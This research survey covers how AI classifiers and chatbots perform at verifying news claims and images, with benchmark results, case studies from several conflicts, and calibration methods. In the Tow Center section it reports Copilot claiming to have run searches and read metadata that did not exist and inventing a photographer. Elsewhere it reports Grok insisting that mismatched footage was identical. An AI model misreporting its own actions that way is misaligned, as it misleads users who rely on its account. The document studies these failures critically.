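$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct verdicts for the two labels, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the errors. Perfect classification gives an MCC of 1, and guessing gives 0. The ten invented news verdicts used earlier to explain accuracy have an MCC of 0.17, although 60% of them are correct.

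| What is new in the test | MCC, familiar articles | MCC, new articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Year, with the same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The classifier performed no worse on news about COVID-19, an event absent from its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about earlier events. Performance fell moderately on unfamiliar publishers and topics, and it fell most when training excluded every publisher on one side of politics.

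This result is less reassuring because the labels apply to publishers, not individual articles. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 of the articles, chosen from across the types of publisher, and found only 30 that seemed non-credible in isolation. A classifier can score well by recognising an unreliable website's writing style, without judging any claim about the virus, but misleading posts from ordinary users don't have that style.

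The drop in scores across years may not be due to the passage of time either. Classifiers trained on any one year from 2020 to 2022 scored about as well on the other two years (0.45 to 0.47) as on their own. Scores were poor mainly on articles from 2017, and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in how the yearly collections were compiled.

Their most useful result for developers is that less varied training data widened the gap between familiar and new publishers. When the training set included only the most prolific publisher of each type, the gap grew from 0.1 to 0.5, even though hundreds of thousands of articles remained. For a dataset such as CrisisMMD, adding more disasters may therefore help more than adding more tweets about the seven it already covers. No one has run the equivalent experiment on CrisisMMD, and results from text may not carry over to images.

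### Claims from after the knowledge cutoff

A model can't tell from style alone whether a bridge really collapsed last night. To test how models handle recent events, Yang and colleagues compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025 in RealFactBench. The models could not search the web but could answer "Unknown".

| Model | MCC, before 2024 | MCC, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
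|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.41 | −0.02 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 0.36 | −0.07 | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.33 | 0.00 | 10.8% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 5.6% | 9.0% |

GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 70.1 to 48.7. It sensibly answered "Unknown" nearly four times as often on the new claims, but still gave a verdict on 71% of them, and overall those verdicts were no better than guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation remained more than half its earlier value. Yang and colleagues attribute the model's strong results partly to its recent release, which gave it more up-to-date knowledge.

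About 42% of RealFactBench's claims come with an image. Including the image reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's "Unknown" answers from 40% to 16% of these claims and raised its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) from 0.13 to 0.37. An image can supply some of the missing context, or show signs of editing, even when the event was absent from the model's training data.

The claims from 2025 might have been harder regardless of what the models knew. Rothermel and colleagues' VeriTaS tests this better, because its claims cover every quarter from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026 and the models have different cutoff dates. Each model's error rose after its own cutoff, whereas harder claims alone should have made every model worse at the same time.

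VeriTaS scores a claim from −1, for false or misleading, to 1, for acceptable as presented, with 0 for "not enough information". The error is the squared difference between the model's score and the correct one. Calling a clearly true claim clearly false gives an error of $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$, while answering 0 gives an error of at most 1. Without search, the average error rose from about 0.6 before the cutoff to more than 0.8 after it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The same pattern appeared in claims without media, so the growing number of videos can't explain the increase.

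Geng and colleagues found no such decline in M4FC, perhaps because the smaller and weaker models they tested had memorised few fact-checks.

### Outdated knowledge of what a picture shows

A model that lacks a current fact often gives an outdated one instead. *MINED* tests this with pictures of people, companies and other subjects whose details change over time. For example, a model has to name the current club of a footballer in a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored highest of 15 models, averaging 63% across the benchmark's tasks. It answered 85% of questions correctly when they included an exact date, but only 34% when they were about the present.

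GPT-4.1 (2025) gave outdated answers to 54% of the questions about the present, irrelevant answers to 18% and current answers to 28%. The 28% is generous, because the model was given four versions of each question and needed only one current answer for the question to count. If a caption correctly names the footballer's new club, a model that learned the old club may label the caption false. A caption that wrongly presents an old photograph as new could pass, because it matches what the model learned.

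Subjects that appeared after training cause a different kind of error. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMEVOKE, a benchmark built from 9,422 news stories and subjects that have emerged since 2024. In one example, a model was shown a Xiaomi SU7, a car from 2024, and asked who makes it. It answered "Porsche". LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, both from 2023, got about 5% and 6% of the questions right.

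Training a model on the new facts worked poorly. After full fine-tuning on material about every item in the benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 18% of questions correctly, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 66 to 25. *MINED* reports better results from editing single facts, with one method reaching 97% when the model was reset after each edit. When the edits accumulated, as they would in a model regularly updated with news, the same method's score fell to 54%.

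### Letting the model search

A model with web search has to find the right page and read it correctly instead of recalling the fact. MMEVOKE roughly separates these two steps. With web search, GPT-4.1 answered 40% of the questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 44% and the search service Perplexity 48%. When Jiang and colleagues instead gave the models a text containing the answer, GPT-4.1 reached 75% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%. Failing to find the right information therefore caused more of these two models' errors than failing to use it. Some remaining errors may be correct answers in different words, because the scoring looks for an exact phrase.

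Accuracy also depends on whether a system searches by text or by image. Jiang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a collection of documents to search. The model answered 37% of news questions correctly when the search matched text and 19% when it matched images. For new subjects such as the car, matching text gave 10% and matching images 32%, presumably because the question doesn't name the subject. A method that used both reached about 40% on each type of question.

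A model that retrieves an outdated page can answer less accurately than one that retrieves nothing. *MINED* gave models outdated text along with questions about the present. With the text, Qwen2-VL 7B (2024) gave the outdated answer 77% of the time, up from 12% without it. GPT-4.1 did so 11% of the time, up from 6%. A small model with search may therefore repeat whatever date or name appears in the first article it finds.

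In RealFactBench, search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 64.5 to 83.8. But to save money, Yang and colleagues retested only the claims that the model had first got wrong, so the score doesn't account for correct verdicts that search might have reversed. With search, the model corrected 53% of its errors, but some of the pages it found may have been the fact-checks that the claims came from.

VeriTaS avoids both problems. Rothermel and colleagues tested the models on every claim with and without search, and excluded pages published after the claim. They used 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. In the table, a verdict is right if the model picks the correct label from "acceptable", "misleading" and "not enough information".

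| Model | Right verdicts, no search | Right verdicts, search | Error on image claims, no search | Error on image claims, search | Error on video claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
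| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.3% | 59.6% | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.70 |

With search, the best models of early 2026 were correct on about nine in ten claims that they could not have memorised. But search made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of correct verdicts, and it slightly increased GPT-4o's error on images. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall error of 0.18 with plain search and 0.28 inside DEFAME, a specialised fact-checking system that searches in multiple rounds.

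Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time on events it knew nothing about, because half of the claims are misleading and it was very good at rejecting those, with an error of 0.05. On acceptable claims its error was 1.21, the same as a model would get by flatly rejecting 30% of them and judging the rest perfectly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 seem to have given more cautious scores, which lowers the number of right verdicts but avoids the heaviest penalties.

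The acceptable claims are also somewhat artificial. Like the extra true claims in M4FC, they come from language models, which in this case corrected false claims but kept the original images and videos. Rothermel and colleagues found no noticeable advantage on the corrected claims, but acknowledge that a model trained or instructed to recognize their style might gain one. The labels seem sound, as human annotators agreed with them on 97.5% of a sample of about 200 claims.

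The claims are in 54 languages, and with search Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well outside English (an error of 0.19) as in English (0.17). GPT-5.2 showed a wider gap, with an error of 0.39 outside English and 0.26 in English. The strongest model in the test therefore had much less trouble with a foreign language than with a missing fact. This comparison is only rough, because fact-checkers cover different subjects in different languages.

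### The first hours of an event

Search reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error on image claims by 70%, even with fact-checks excluded. Recycled pictures probably account for part of this reduction. If someone posts a photograph of a bridge that collapsed in 2019 and says it collapsed last night, a search within minutes of the post can find pages that disprove the claim, because they have been online for years.

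A genuine photograph of last night's bridge collapse has no such history. In the first hour, a search may return nothing about it, or only posts that repeat the same caption. A fabricated picture of the collapse would give the same result, so the search cannot distinguish them. A model that treats missing evidence as a sign of falsehood will reject real pictures, much as GPT-4o-mini did in Li and colleagues' experiment with newly generated images, while a model that counts repeated captions as confirmation will accept the fabrication. Verhoeven and colleagues note that even human experts typically need context that is not available while news is emerging.

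Early reports also change. A place name or death toll from the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, and a model like Qwen2-VL, which copies from the text it finds, will repeat the earlier version.

VeriTaS probably makes search look more useful than it would be at this stage, because its claims had already attracted a fact-checker's attention and many had presumably circulated for some time. A filter based on dates also can't show how accuracy changes from one hour to the next. To measure that, researchers would have to save search results at several times after an event and give each set to the same model. For now, the best evidence about the first hours comes from people who asked chatbots about pictures from conflicts while the fighting continued.

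## What happened when people used chatbots to verify images of breaking news

The people in these cases used general chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Grok, rather than classifiers built for the task. A chatbot answers in free text, often after a web search, so a wrong answer can come from misreading the picture, finding the wrong pages or drawing a bad conclusion from accurate material. Sometimes the chatbot does not search at all. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told the magazine *Wired* that the capture had not happened. When researchers asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) attributes the difference to ChatGPT's inconsistency about when it searches, since the model was unlikely to have new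 training data after two days.

Most of the field evidence concerns Grok, because X users can tag it under any post and its answers are public. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 17.8% were requests to verify something.

### Ten agency photographs

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran the most systematic test in the summer of 2025, described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. Researchers gave ten news photographs by photojournalists from prominent agencies to the then-current versions of Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and to two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5). They asked whether each photograph was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it.

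An answer counted as a success only if it gave the right location, date and photographer. This standard is strict, since a moderator may not care who took a picture. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) met it. GPT-5 succeeded just over a quarter of the time. If each of the seven chatbots received 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 successful answers and the other six gave about three in total. The chatbots did best on locations and worst on photographers.

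Many of the chatbots' errors came from how they searched. A reverse image search compares a picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of stored pictures. The chatbots mostly described the photograph in words and searched for those, although GPT-5 sometimes seemed to search by image. This worked once for Perplexity, which used a Spanish-format number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy brown water in a photograph of the 2024 Valencia floods to eventually find the right day and photographer. Grok used many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach", and answered Venice, Italy. The o4-mini-high version of ChatGPT mistook a Moroccan kitchen wrecked by an earthquake for one shelled in Ukraine, because the same description fits both.

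Only some of these failures can be due to unfamiliar events. Most of the chatbots mistook Pope Leo XIV, elected a few months before the test, for one of his predecessors. But the Moroccan earthquake had happened almost two years before the test, and reverse image search could find published copies of the photographs.

Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza partly on the grounds that such a striking scene would have appeared in reputable news outlets, where it had not found the image. Some verdicts changed when the researchers uploaded a screenshot instead of the downloaded file, which is a simple covariate shift.

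How confident the chatbots sounded was a poor guide to their accuracy. They often hedged correct verdicts with "likely" or "appears to be", while some wrong answers were detailed and certain. Given a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot claimed to have run several reverse image searches and read the file's metadata, though the file had none. It then attributed the picture to a "John Smith" at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. In "Deep Research" mode, the chatbots declined to answer less often but were not necessarily more accurate.

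All ten photographs were authentic, so a chatbot that called every picture real would have scored perfectly on that question. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, ran the opposite test for NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to make 20 videos of false news claims, then asked three chatbots two questions about each video, whether it was real and whether it was AI-generated. They asked both questions with Sora's visible watermark in place and again after removing it with a free tool. The table counts refusals to answer as failures.

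| Chatbot | Failed, watermark removed | Failed, watermark visible | Disclosed that it could not detect AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The chatbots thus relied heavily on the watermark, which anyone can remove. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but did not explain why ChatGPT's answers rarely include that caveat. Google said it had announced verification only for content made with its own tools. In a small check, Gemini recognised all five images from Google's Nano Banana Pro generator. xAI, the developer of Grok, did not respond.

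Together, the two tests show that chatbots can be wrong when they call an image "real" and when they call it "fake", so a user cannot correct for the problem by always distrusting one of those verdicts.

### The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, Grok misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. It also said a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's response to Indian strikes. The news agency AFP reported both cases in an article that Dawn published as *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025). The article collects known failures and gives no count of correct answers, so it shows only that such errors happened.

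Both videos were real footage attributed to the wrong event, like the flood photograph captioned with the wrong city. Grok also accepted fabricated footage as real. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, describes a deepfake from the same conflict in which a Pakistani military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Grok replied that there was no evidence the video was AI-generated.

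A chatbot's wrong answer can also help a false post spread. After Grok labeled an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda genuine, many users cited its answer as proof, according to AFP's fact-checkers.

### The Israel-Iran war of June 2025

A month later, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington policy group, collected a much larger sample. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* starts from about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. The researchers used GPT-4.1 (2025) to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the conflict, almost half of which dealt with misinformation and verification. They used this sample to map what people asked about, but did not check the accuracy of every post. Their findings about errors come from Grok's answers under a few popular posts.

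One post, viewed more than 6.8 million times, showed an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and presented it as Tel Aviv's. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and Grok answered 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the answers confirmed damage at Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% confirmed damage at some other airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite verdicts within the same minute. The video stayed the same and the questions were similar, which shows that much of the variation in Grok's answers did not come from the video.

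Some of Grok's answers included the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" as text in the video, whose only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Some answers attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on the airport on 4 May, a real event that the video did not show. Under another AI-generated video, of collapsing buildings, Grok relied on accurate coverage of the war from CNN, CBS News and *Newsweek* to conclude that the footage was authentic. That coverage made the video more plausible but did not establish that it was real.

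Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute after it was posted, and cited it 67 times when calling the airport video inauthentic. Other answers still treated the footage as real. The improvement came from the people who wrote the note, so it gives no reason to expect Grok to do better on a new fake that no one has corrected yet.

A person who asked about the video before then had about a one-in-three chance of getting a false confirmation. They could have noticed the problem by reading Grok's replies to other people, but Bobek and colleagues found that these replies usually reach small audiences and that 76.8% of users in their sample had invoked Grok only once.

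Grok sometimes gave no verdict. The researchers examined more than 170 of its answers under a post claiming that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim. The post's author had made the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke.

Other chatbots also had trouble verifying images of this war, according to NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). NPR's reporters asked them about photos and videos that supposedly showed the fighting. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from the war, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude said it could not authenticate the material.

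NPR also reports that in the same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, shared a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some people submitted it to ChatGPT, which labeled it fake, and accusations against Newsom spread online. A team led by Hany Farid, a specialist in media forensics, established that the photograph was authentic.

### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of a war between Iran and a coalition of the United States and Israel, a missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Users asked Grok where and when a video of the aftermath had been filmed. Chandra documents three incompatible answers within about a day:

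- Grok first placed the video in Peshawar, Pakistan, after the Taliban's attack on a school there in 2014. When a user asked for proof, it linked to an NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When another pointed this out, it insisted that the two were identical.
- It told other users that the video came from Kabul and showed an attack on a girls' school in 2021. It added that news of the Iranian strike came only from Iran's state media.
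- Later it correctly identified the school in Minab, and said that the picture matched the day's event "100%".

The investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy located the building in Minab by comparing the video with maps. Grok expressed the right answer with as much certainty as the two wrong ones, so a user could not have told them apart by tone. In its Kabul answer, Grok correctly noted that there was little independent reporting in the first hours, but wrongly treated this as a reason to think the video was recycled.

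ASL19, an organisation that works with the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh, reviewed more of Grok's answers from this war in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*. The review describes a few striking cases and doesn't give the total number of answers examined. Grok identified footage of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza as a recent scene in Tehran, and accepted an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Israel as genuine. When asked to read the writing on a missile in an altered picture, it answered "Death to Israel", although the actual words were about "Epstein Island victims".

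The chatbot also said that a photograph of freshly dug graves for the Minab victims was taken in Jakarta, and it gave other users different explanations of the same picture. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called a photograph of the graves AI-generated before later checks confirmed that it was authentic. A chatbot answer that wrongly places the graves in Indonesia appears to support such denials.

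*Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, the same review on Factnameh's own site, says in its subtitle that Grok answered inconsistently in Persian and English, but its only worked example compares English with Arabic. Grok gave wrong answers about the video of missiles in both languages. When asked in English, it called the video real footage of Iranian strikes and supplied a date, and when asked in Arabic, it linked the video to Gaza.

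Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute's media literacy project suggests that the answers differed because the words of the question push the model towards different guesses. They may also have differed by chance. Grok had given opposite answers to similar questions about the airport video within a minute, so one answer in each language isn't enough to show the effect of language. Measuring that effect would require asking the same question many times in Persian, Arabic and English and comparing the shares of correct answers.

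Grok did better when it could find a professional fact-check. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 3 replies in which Grok mentioned the fact-checker Factnameh on the day before the war, 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. Many of these replies used Factnameh's findings to trace footage to Minab or to identify AI-generated pictures. This sample has the opposite bias to the first review, since it includes only replies for which a fact-checker had relevant findings. Together, the two samples are consistent with Grok being unreliable until someone publishes a correction that it can retrieve.

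### Answers before and after a fact-check

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing an article on it, then asked again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), Grok 4 (2025) and ChatGPT 5 (2025).

Full Fact listed 39 major errors recorded over five months, 33 before publication and 6 afterwards. Each entry covers one claim, but some include wrong answers from as many as four models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Full Fact does not say how many questions were asked, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate.

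Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or videos. In 14 of these, at least one model accepted an AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake image or video as real. For example, both Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral. In two more, ChatGPT mistook a video game clip and a scene from an Egyptian television series for news footage. The other 11 involve real footage. In ten of them a model assigned it to the wrong event or place, and in only one did a model call it AI-generated, whereas every chatbot in the Tow Center test rejected a real photograph. The difference probably reflects the material, because Full Fact mostly investigates claims that turn out to be false.

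The failures extended beyond distant countries. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT gave a street and a date in October 2024.

The chatbots often did better after Full Fact published its articles. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane now gave the right answer. Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other errors. Five errors persisted. For example, two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. In a sixth case, Grok stopped accepting a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. Some answers might have improved without the articles, since they vary from one attempt to the next, but the corrections that cite Full Fact are hard to explain any other way.

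OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a programming interface instead of the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The use of links limits any conclusion about vision, because a model that cannot open a link has to guess from the question and whatever it finds online. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were already online, so it doesn't show how the newer version would have answered before they were published. X did not respond.

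### How often chatbots are wrong in use

Reporters and fact-checkers notice a chatbot's answer when it is wrong, so their examples cannot give an error rate. Studies of random samples come closer, but they cover all kinds of posts, not just images of breaking news. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdict matched a human fact-checker's 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, as Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*. On ordinary posts, Grok's rate of agreement with fact-checkers was therefore not far below their rate of agreement with each other. The study also weakens OpenAI's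 first objection to Full Fact's method, at least for Grok, because versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did.

These figures provide little evidence about images. Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10% of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". Only about 5% of the answered requests concerned the authenticity of an image or video. That is still some 1,500 requests in the sample, or roughly 15,000 on X in two months. The real number is probably much higher, because the search phrases did not include "is this real", which Chomnalez and Marchl describe as the most common way of asking Grok about a video.

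The conflict cases also don't show that unfamiliar events cause more errors than familiar ones, because nobody asked Grok the same questions about comparable footage from an older war. The Tow Center's tests with photographs of older events suggest that the chatbots would have made many mistakes on that footage too.

### Tests of newer versions

Later tests are more favorable to chatbots with search, though none repeats the Tow Center's questions on the models of late 2026. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. But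 the questions contained no images, and NewsGuard had already published reports on the narratives.

Chatbots still disagreed about images in September 2026, when an altered photograph of a White House dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, circulated online. Grok repeatedly called the photograph authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

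Chatbots have improved more clearly at finding where a photograph was taken. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested newer models for the investigative group Bellingcat, after Anthropic had claimed that its models were approaching superhuman ability with outdoor photographs. They found big improvements but concluded that human investigators remain essential. A correct location also doesn't establish the date. In Full Fact's test, ChatGPT and all three Gemini models mistook a video of the September 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" march for one of the May 2026 march of the same name.

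## Whether confidence gives warning of the errors

Chatbots often worded wrong answers about war footage as firmly as right ones. Moderation systems usually rely on a numerical confidence score instead. For a threshold on that score to catch errors, scores need to fall when a new event makes the classifier less accurate. On any one day, wrong verdicts also need to score lower than right ones.

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The invented classifier that relied only on logos had an ECE of 0 on political videos, but no threshold could pick out its mistakes. Researchers measure this separation with the AUC, which here is the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Useless scores give an AUC of 50%.

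### Three kinds of confidence

Fusion classifiers and CLIP-style models produce a class probability. A generative VLM provides two other signals of confidence. One is the answer-token probability, which comes from the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". The other is the confidence stated in its written answer, either as a number or with an adverb such as "certainly".

If the model writes an explanation before its answer, the answer-token probability mainly reflects how clearly the explanation leads to the verdict. Once the explanation asserts that a meme insults a religious group, "hateful" is the natural next word, even if the assertion is false. Some companies do not release token probabilities. For such models, *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking the same question 16 times and counting the verdicts.

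Confident wording is a weak sign that a model's answer is right, and a weaker one outside English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often confidently worded answers to text questions were wrong. For GPT-4o (2024), the share was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin, the highest of the languages tested. For Llama 3.1 8B (2024), it was 49% across languages, and the Llama models were about equally accurate whether they worded an answer confidently or tentatively.

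### CLIP after tuning and adaptation

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP by training only a few parameters. It replaces the fixed words around each label, such as "a photo of a", with vectors and adjusts only those. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tuned CLIP (2021) on some of a dataset's classes, using 16 images per class, then tested it on those classes and others from the same dataset. The table gives averages over 11 datasets of objects, scenes, textures and actions, with ECE in percentage points.

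| Version of CLIP | Accuracy, trained classes | ECE, trained classes | Accuracy, new classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 69.5% | 3.58 | 74.3% | 4.43 |
| CoOp (2021) | 81.0% | 6.35 | 68.3% | 12.45 |
| MaPLe (2022) | 82.4% | 3.19 | 75.2% | 5.76 |
| KgCoOp (2023) | 81.2% | 6.02 | 73.7% | 3.71 |

Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuned models were underconfident on trained classes, because the winning label's lead over the runner-up was too small, and overconfident on new classes, because the lead was too large. CoOp's accuracy on new aircraft types was only 25%, with an ECE of 30 points, so its average confidence there was probably about 55%. A system with one confidence threshold would therefore send moderators too many posts from trained classes and too few from new ones.

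The effect depends on the method, since KgCoOp had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on new classes than untuned CLIP. A new class here is also a new label, as when a relief organisation adds "landslide" to its list of damage types. Calibration could differ on images of a new hurricane that are classified under existing labels.

Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model on unlabelled posts as they arrive, has a similar side effect. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods with CLIP on four variants of ImageNet, including one of sketches and one of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The last two columns show ECE after two corrections that leave the labels unchanged.

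| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.2% | 4.97 | – | – |
| TPT (2022) | 59.8% | 12.09 | 6.74 | 5.64 |
| TDA (2024) | 58.5% | 10.93 | 7.05 | 5.59 |
| DPE (2024) | 63.9% | 22.37 | 10.80 | 6.68 |
| TPS (2025) | 63.2% | 28.47 | 14.14 | 8.19 |
| DLAE (2026) | 64.1% | 21.47 | 10.26 | 6.67 |

Every method raised accuracy and at least doubled the calibration error. Much of the increase came from images whose predicted label did not change. On one of the four variants, TPS kept CLIP's original label for 66% of the images but raised the average confidence in those labels by 30 points without making them more accurate.

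ZAEC, the correction that Jiang and colleagues propose, undoes this sharpening image by image. It compares the entropy $H$ of the adapted prediction with that of the original one, $p_i^{\text{ZS}}$. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, ZAEC divides the adapted scores $z_i$ by the smallest temperature that restores it:

$$T_i = \min\{T \ge 1 : H(\text{softmax}(z_i/T)) = H(p_i^{\text{ZS}})\}$$

If CLIP first calls a building intact with probability 0.70 and, after adaptation, calls it damaged with probability 0.95, a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the second probability to 0.70 and keeps the label "damaged". The correction needs no labelled images, but the corrected confidence can only be as reliable as CLIP's original confidence. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs on which CLIP was originally underconfident, DPE adaptation had lowered the ECE from 5.07 to 1.69, and the ZAEC correction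 raised it to 5.38.

CLIP's original confidence stayed fairly well calibrated when the image format changed. Between ordinary ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 46.1%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 1.96 to 4.87. Most of the fall in accuracy was therefore matched by a fall in confidence. This is the most encouraging result on the subject, although CLIP had probably seen many drawings in training, and naming an object is easier than judging a caption.

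### Training a model to doubt its verdicts on memes

Mei and colleagues measured the calibration of two generative VLMs that explain a meme before judging it, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B (both 2025). Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its final answer token, and expected calibration error (ECE) is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | ECE, 3B | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes, 3B | ECE, 7B | Macro-F1 on Hateful Memes, 7B |
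|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 52.5 | 0.301 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuning on labels | 0.486 | 62.3 | 0.234 | 74.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.394 | 63.4 | 0.221 | 74.5 |
| ExPO-HM | 0.232 | 74.7 | 0.160 | 81.1 |

The first figure, 0.525, is very high, and overconfidence alone cannot explain it if it comes from the binary task. With two labels, accuracy is never lower than macro-F1, and the untrained 3B model's macro-F1 was at least 52.5 on each of the paper's three datasets. Even if the model had been certain of every answer, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have been at most 0.475. Answers in the wrong format may have added to the error. Mei and colleagues do not name the dataset behind the calibration figures, but all three are established English collections that they also used for training. The figures therefore measure calibration on a familiar benchmark,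 not on memes from another country.

ExPO-HM trains a model in three steps:

1. Fine-tune it on memes together with a written policy manual that describes each kind of attack and each protected group.
2. Use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an explanation and a verdict and receives a reward. The first half of this training uses detailed labels such as the type of attack. The second half mixes these with the simple choice between hateful and harmless.
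3. Throughout the reinforcement learning, add a reward that depends on the entropy of the verdict once the explanation is fixed.

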